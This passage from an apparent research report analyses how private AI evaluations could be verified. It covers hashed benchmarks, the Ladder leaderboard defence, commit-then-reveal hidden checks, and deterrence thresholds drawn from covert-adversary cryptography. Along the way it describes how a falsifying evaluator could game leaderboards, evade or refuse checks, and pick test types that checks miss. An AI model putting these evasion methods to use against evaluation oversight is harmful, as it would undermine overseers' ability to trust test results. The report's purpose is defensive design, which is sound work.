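Hashing hides the answers from the public, but a model's owner could still raise its score by hiring virologists to answer the published questions and training the model on their answers. The questions themselves might also be dangerous, since readers can infer from a question about an obscure laboratory step that the step matters. Hashmarks are therefore better suited to letting many people measure existing knowledge than to preventing a determined company from preparing for the biology test.

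### Limiting repeated attempts

Even if nobody reads the questions, repeated scores can reveal a lot about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 500 true-or-false questions and someone submits 101 sheets of random answers. Each sheet will get about 250 right, give or take 11. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 250, which makes all the sheets slightly better than chance, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 64 percent, although the person knows nothing and would get 50 percent on new questions.

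Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a defence for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it is clearly better than the team's previous best. Let $R_{t-1}$ be the error rate currently on display, $r_t$ the error rate of the new entry on the hidden test, and $\eta$ a fixed step. The leaderboard then shows

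$$R_t=\begin{cases}[r_t]_\eta & \text{if } r_t<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $[r_t]_\eta$ means $r_t$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. With a step of one percentage point and a displayed error rate of 40 percent, an entry with an error rate of 39.4 percent would leave the display at 40. An entry with 38.7 percent would change it to 39. If the team then submitted a much worse entry, the display would stay at 39.

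This defeats the trick with the random sheets, because most of them would produce no change and the person couldn't tell which were better than chance. The display can improve only a limited number of times (about 100 with a one-point step), so even thousands of entries reveal a limited amount. Blum and Hardt use this fact to prove that with $n$ questions and $k$ entries, the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than

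$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a leaderboard that shows every score, they find that the error grows with the square root of the number of entries.

The proof helps little in practice with a test as small as the institute's. With 500 questions and 100 entries, it guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 40 percentage points of the true one, at 95 percent confidence. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduced a randomised version that needs about six times as many questions, rather than eight, to halve the error bound.

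The experiments are more encouraging. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while a version of the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real entries from a competition run by the company Kaggle, the Ladder's rankings did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, though there had been little overfitting to correct. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack that exploits the information the Ladder still releases about the best entry. The paper proposes a variant that replaces the real score with an estimate from a random resample of the hidden data, and reports that it compared favourably with the original.

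The Ladder could protect a meta-evaluation suite that kept some of its checks secret. Evaluators could submit drafts, but would get feedback only when a draft was clearly better than their previous best. This would also frustrate honest evaluators, who need to know what went wrong to fix it. Blum and Hardt's simplest version assumes that nobody uses several accounts, but a state could easily submit drafts through several organisations. If the whole suite is public, the Ladder is useless, because evaluators can run every check themselves.

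### Secrecy also protects bad tests

Hiding questions keeps model owners from preparing for them, but it also keeps critics from finding mistakes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P4Bench* that with a private benchmark, the public must trust the organiser to validate the problems, run the evaluation, check the answers and report the scores. FrontierMath's many errors illustrate this problem. *P4Bench* proposes zero-knowledge proofs to make evaluations publicly verifiable.

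Bucknall and colleagues advise matching secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject, which would still leave the biology test hidden. They also suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators whose tests the public can't see. They see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

Accreditation would help with the biology test, but the public would have to trust the accreditors. Evaluators can solve part of the problem by publishing their method, including the scoring program, while keeping the questions private. This could expose faults like the one in the LM Evaluation Harness, which was in the scoring program, but not those in FrontierMath, which were in the problems and answers. *TRUCE* describes a system for private benchmarking and discusses ways to audit a hidden dataset's quality.

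The institute could also open old questions to outside criticism. Truong and colleagues advise evaluators to replace hidden questions regularly because models may eventually see them. If the institute replaced its 500 questions every year, it could show the retired set to the company's biologists and other experts with clearance. If they found 30 faulty questions, the new set would probably contain about as many, provided the same people had written it in the same way. This would work well against honest mistakes, but a dishonest institute could retire a good set each year and plant its five questions in the next one.

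## Do checks revealed only after commitment make falsified evaluations harder to produce?

An evaluator can practise on a public suite of checks until its falsified test passes. In the fifth approach that Harack and colleagues list, the evaluator must commit to its test before seeing the checks, which removes this opportunity. This should discourage an evaluator that fears exposure, but nobody has measured by how much, because there seems to be no published trial of such a protocol on an AI evaluation.

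### How the protocol works

For the biology test, it might go like this:

1. The institute publishes its declaration and the hash of a file containing the 500 questions, the answer key and the scoring code. It can no longer change any of them unnoticed.
2. The checker reveals a set of checks that the institute has never seen.
3. The institute reads each check and either allows it or refuses it.
4. An enclave confirms that the institute's file matches the hash, runs the permitted checks on it, and reports whether each result fits the declaration.
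5. If the agreement says so, the checker can come back in later years with checks that nobody had invented when the institute committed.

Harack and colleagues give only an outline, and using an enclave is one way to fill it in. An institute with a falsified test could either allow the checks and risk exposure or refuse a check that is clearly harmless. Harack and colleagues expect either outcome to embarrass the institute in front of its peers, who might also decide that it had broken the agreement.

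The checker should also commit to its checks before it sees any results. Otherwise it could use the result of one check to design another that would embarrass an honest institute.

The checks also need to follow soon after the commitment. Harack and colleagues warn that if a party never has to reveal any of the information it commits to, that information could be a lie. The institute could publish the hash of a file full of nonsense, and nobody would know until someone tried to use the file.

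### When does falsifying stop paying?

Let $G$ be what an evaluator gains if nobody notices that its test is false, $L$ what it loses if the checks expose it, and $p$ the probability that they do. If honesty is worth zero, the expected value of falsifying is $(1-p)G-pL$. This is negative when

$$p>\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from going undetected, falsifying an evaluation leads to an expected loss once the probability of detection exceeds 25 percent. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) traces this way of comparing penalties with gains to the economist Gary Becker.

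Suppose each unseen check independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a false test. One check isn't enough to deter this evaluator, but two would expose the false test 36 percent of the time, since $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and ten would expose it 89 percent of the time.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If an honest test has a 1 percent chance of failing any one check, it has nearly a 10 percent chance of failing at least one of ten. The parties could avoid most of these false alarms by accusing an evaluator only when its test fails two checks. Here is how the two rules would work for 1,000 evaluations, of which 100 are false:

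| Rule for an accusation | False tests exposed | Honest evaluators accused |
|---|---|---|
| One failed check out of ten | 89 of 100 | 86 of 900 |
| Two failed checks out of ten | 62 of 100 | 4 of 900 |

The second rule seems clearly better. Under the first, almost half the accusations would be wrong. The second exposes fewer false tests, but the 62 percent it exposes is still far above the 25 percent needed for deterrence.

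False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest evaluators get punished too. If an honest evaluator faces an accusation with probability $q$, honesty is worth $-qL$ instead of zero, and falsifying stops paying only when

$$p>\frac{G+qL}{G+L}.$$

If the loss is still three times the gain, the first rule raises the threshold from 25 to 32 percent, and the second barely changes it. An honest evaluator might also refuse to join a scheme that would falsely accuse it one time in ten.

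These figures assume that the checks are independent, but checks can share a weakness, just as several institutes' tests can. If every check looks for odd patterns in scores, for example, the five camouflage pictures in the vehicle test will probably pass all of them. Suppose that none of the checks can detect half of all false tests, the same half in each case, and that each check exposes 40 percent of the rest. Each check still exposes 20 percent of false tests on average, but ten together expose only about 50 percent, and a hundred do no better. A well-informed falsifier would be even less likely to be caught, because it would choose a kind of test that the checks can't detect. The parties therefore need to know how often the checks would catch the best-prepared falsifier, which may be much less often than they catch an average one.

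### What cryptographers mean by a deterrent

Cryptographers have studied protocols in which cheating is possible but risky. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments better than the two usual assumptions, that people follow the protocol or that they will do anything to break it.

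In Aumann and Lindell's main example, two parties want to compute something together without showing each other their data. The first party prepares an encrypted version of the program, called a garbled circuit, and could secretly prepare the wrong program. Their protocol, which also uses cut-and-choose, therefore has the first party prepare two circuits. The second party picks one at random, opens it to check that it is right, and uses the other for the computation. If one of the two circuits is wrong, the second party has a 50 percent chance of opening it. If there are ten circuits and the second party opens nine, the chance of catching a single wrong one rises to 90 percent.

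Aumann and Lindell call this guaranteed minimum the deterrence factor, $\varepsilon$. In a protocol with deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$. This probability applies to each attempt, so a party that cheats only one time in a hundred still runs the full risk when it does. If the honest parties don't detect the cheating, the cheater may learn their secrets or change the result.

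For a private evaluation, a deterrence factor of 0.5 would mean that any method of submitting a falsified test would fail at least half the time. Cryptographers can prove such a figure for circuits because anyone who opens a circuit can tell whether it computes the agreed function. There is no equally exact way to tell whether a biology question has a hidden purpose.

The parties could estimate the detection rate by experiment. If a team wrote 40 falsified tests and the hidden checks exposed 12, the estimated rate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 18 to 45 percent, so the parties still wouldn't know whether the true rate exceeded 25 percent. The estimate would also cover only the falsification methods the team had thought of, so it couldn't serve as a guaranteed minimum.

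A checker can use cut-and-choose on an evaluation's questions repeatedly because each random choice is new, but a hidden check loses much of its value once the evaluator has read it. The parties should therefore use random choices wherever they can and save hidden checks for faults that random choices can't expose.

The timing of the checks also affects what a cheater can learn. In the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three versions of their definition, a cheater learns nothing if the protocol catches it, whereas in the middle one it may still learn the other party's secrets. To get the equivalent of the strongest version, the checker should finish its checks before the company's model enters the enclave. It could use reference models for any check that needs a model. If the checker found the camouflage pictures at that stage, the testing state would never learn whether its rival's model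 could recognise them.

### What does it mean if an evaluator refuses a check?

A falsifier may refuse a check that it expects to expose it. Asharov and Orlandi discuss the same tactic in cryptography in *Calling out Cheaters*. A cheater that can answer only one of two possible challenges will stop if it receives the other. The honest party will then suspect cheating but have no proof.

The cryptographic remedy is to make the cheater decide before it knows the challenge. The cheater must supply its answers to every possible challenge, and a method called oblivious transfer lets the honest party receive only the answer it asked for, without the cheater learning which one that was.

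Under an evaluation agreement, the institute could similarly promise in advance to accept any check within published limits, and the enclave would run those checks without further approval. The limits might allow ten checks, each built from approved operations and reporting only "pass" or "fail". An institute with a falsified test would then have to decide, before seeing the checks, whether to withdraw.

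But some refusals are honest. A checker could ask whether more than 20 of the institute's questions mention a particular virus. It might say it wants to confirm the test's coverage, but the answer would also reveal which threats worry the institute. Harack and colleagues assume that a party can always refuse a check that would reveal important secrets. When the same problem arises in inspections of a developer's algorithms, they expect "a kind of dance" in which the two sides keep proposing different ways to show compliance, and they say it is unclear where this would end.

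Refusing a check is stronger evidence of falsification when honest evaluators rarely refuse it. Suppose 10 percent of tests are falsified and falsifiers refuse a certain check 40 percent of the time. If honest evaluators refuse it only 1 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the test is falsified to 82 percent. If they refuse it 20 percent of the time because it asks about something sensitive, the probability rises only to 18 percent. So a refusal is strong evidence only if the check is clearly harmless, and the two sides may disagree about whether it is.

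A neutral reviewer could read the check and the institute's reasons for refusing it, then report only whether the refusal was reasonable. Combining this review with published limits seems to be the best available option. Ten pass-or-fail checks can reveal at most ten bits about the questions, which the institute could probably tolerate if the checker were a domestic company. A state might refuse to reveal even one bit about certain subjects to a rival, and the protocol has no good way to handle that.

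Evaluators might also claim that a technical fault prevented a check from running. Under Aumann and Lindell's basic definition, stopping halfway may count as cheating. They argue that honest parties can save their work before each step and restart after a crash, so a crash is a poor excuse for stopping. The institute could similarly leave an encrypted copy of its committed file with a neutral body, so that a failed check could run again.

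### What if the evaluator has little to lose?

The calculation so far uses a loss from exposure of three times the falsifier's hoped-for gain. If the loss is only a third of that gain, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 25 to 75 percent.

Deterrence is weaker still if the falsifier keeps its gain after exposure, as a spy would. The expected value of falsifying is then $G-pL$, so $p$ has to exceed $G/L$ to deter falsification. If $L$ is three times $G$, $p$ has to exceed 33 percent. If $L$ is smaller than $G$, even certain detection won't deter the spy. *When One Leak Pays Forever* emphasises that a leak is irreversible. If the testing state learns that a rival's model can't detect its tanks, it may benefit for as long as that weakness lasts, so $G$ could be very large.

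Asharov and Orlandi point out that the loss also depends on who finds out. If a powerful company cheats a private citizen and only the citizen knows, the company may not care, because nobody else has a reason to believe the citizen. They designed a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating that anyone can verify. The certificate must not reveal the honest party's secrets, and nobody should be able to forge one to frame an innocent party. They expect public humiliation or legal consequences to hurt the cheater far more than losing one partner's trust. If publicity raised the loss from three times the gain to nine times, the threshold would fall from 25 to 10 percent.

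In the evaluation protocol, the enclave could sign a statement that the test with a certain hash failed the check with a certain hash. This would prove the failure to anyone who trusted the enclave, without revealing any questions. The proof would be most persuasive for exact checks. If the declaration defines the score as the number of correct answers, and the private code reports 133 when 125 answers are correct, the institute can hardly dispute the failure. If a statistical check gives an unlikely result, the institute can blame chance, and some honest institutes will be right. Aumann and Lindell avoid this problem by requiring that honest parties almost never face an accusation, because otherwise every cheater could blame a fault in the protocol. Statistical checks of an AI evaluation can't easily meet that standard.

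A commercial evaluator could also put down a deposit. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which is about false reports in supply chains, gives the deposit needed to deter a single lie as

$$S>\frac{1-p}{p}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gain from lying. This is the earlier threshold rearranged, with $S$ as the loss. If two checks give a 36 percent chance of detection, a testing firm that hopes to earn $200,000 from a biased evaluation would have to deposit about $356,000. The formula assumes that the firm acts only once and doesn't mind risk. According to *ECO/CPO-DAG*, repeated dealings and a dislike of risk would strengthen the deterrent, but it would be weaker if the lie also brought benefits beyond that one transaction.

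Deposits would be less useful between major powers, because no court could force them to pay and the secrets may be worth more than any plausible sum. Harack and colleagues do not cover most forms of enforcement, including sanctions. They do suggest that a national regulator publicly vouch for each algorithm, so that a later failure would also damage the regulator's credibility. A government could similarly endorse its institute's tests. Harack and colleagues expect the regulator's vouching to make cheating only slightly less attractive, which seems realistic, because a government that ordered the deception itself would have accepted the risk to its credibility.

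### Staying ahead of the evaluators

Harack and colleagues acknowledge that each hidden check works in this way only once. After the checker reveals it, evaluators can prepare their next tests to pass it. If 30 evaluators a year submitted tests on different days and each faced ten new checks, the checker would need 300 checks. The checker could reduce this to ten by having everyone commit by the same date and then revealing the same ten checks to all. Evaluators would have to wait for the next date, which could be a problem if a company wanted to release a model sooner. Once revealed, the checks could join the public suite and still help find honest mistakes.

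New checks may also become easier to predict. Suppose ten new checks each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a false test in the first year, and evaluators learn enough from past checks to cut this chance by a quarter each year. The ten checks would expose 89 percent of false tests in the first year, 70 percent in the third and only 24 percent in the eighth, which is below the threshold of 25 percent. The rate of learning is invented, but the example shows that ten new checks a year won't be enough if they all rely on the same few ideas. Checkers would need to keep finding different kinds of check, and nobody knows how many kinds exist.

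The possibility of future checks partly compensates for this. An evaluator can prepare for every check it has seen, but once it has committed to a test, it can't adapt that test to checks invented later. If someone invents one new check a year, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of exposing an old falsified test, the chance of exposure reaches 67 percent after five years and 89 percent after ten. Later checks may also be better than today's. For example, an improved AI model running inside an enclave might recognise a suspicious question that current tools miss.

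But the falsifier benefits immediately, while any loss comes later. Suppose it would keep its gain if exposed but suffer a loss three times as large. If each year of delay makes that loss matter 10 percent less to it, the expected loss over ten years is worth about 1.9 times the gain, which should be enough to deter it. If the reduction is 40 percent a year, perhaps because the officials responsible expect to leave office soon, the expected loss is worth only 0.7 times the gain, so it still gains by falsifying.

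Harack and colleagues think a potentially endless series of unseen tests would be politically daunting for anyone whose material doesn't match its declaration. It could also daunt honest evaluators. Good institutes make mistakes, as FrontierMath's many corrections show, and a later check might make an old mistake look like fraud. The agreement should therefore require that each test be judged only against its original declaration, and should let evaluators report their own errors without penalty.

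Waiting can also resolve some refusals. A check that would reveal too much about the biology questions today might be harmless in three years, after the institute has retired them. The institute could therefore set a later date for the check instead of refusing it. This would work poorly for questions that contain dangerous knowledge, which may still be dangerous after the questions are retired.

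### What the enclave pilots did instead

The two enclave pilots required each side to approve the other's code before the run. Beers and Toner report that in the 2024 rehearsal, the enclave produced certificates proving that it ran only approved code. Neither that rehearsal nor the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe for the 2026 pilot included checks kept hidden until the evaluator had committed to its test. A party that disliked what it saw could withhold its approval without penalty.

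Most earlier research offers little help because many proposals for private or verifiable audits don't try to hide the test from the model owner, as Bucknall and colleagues found. One even requires the owner to read and approve all the audit code.

A first trial could use public questions instead of secret ones. One team would use them to write a mixture of honest and falsified tests and commit to those tests, and a second team would then apply checks that the first had never seen. If the organisers paid the first team for every falsified test that passed, they could roughly estimate how often the checks catch people who are trying to evade them. They could also count how often the second team wrongly flagged an honest test, and repeat the trial to see how quickly the first team learned to evade the checks.
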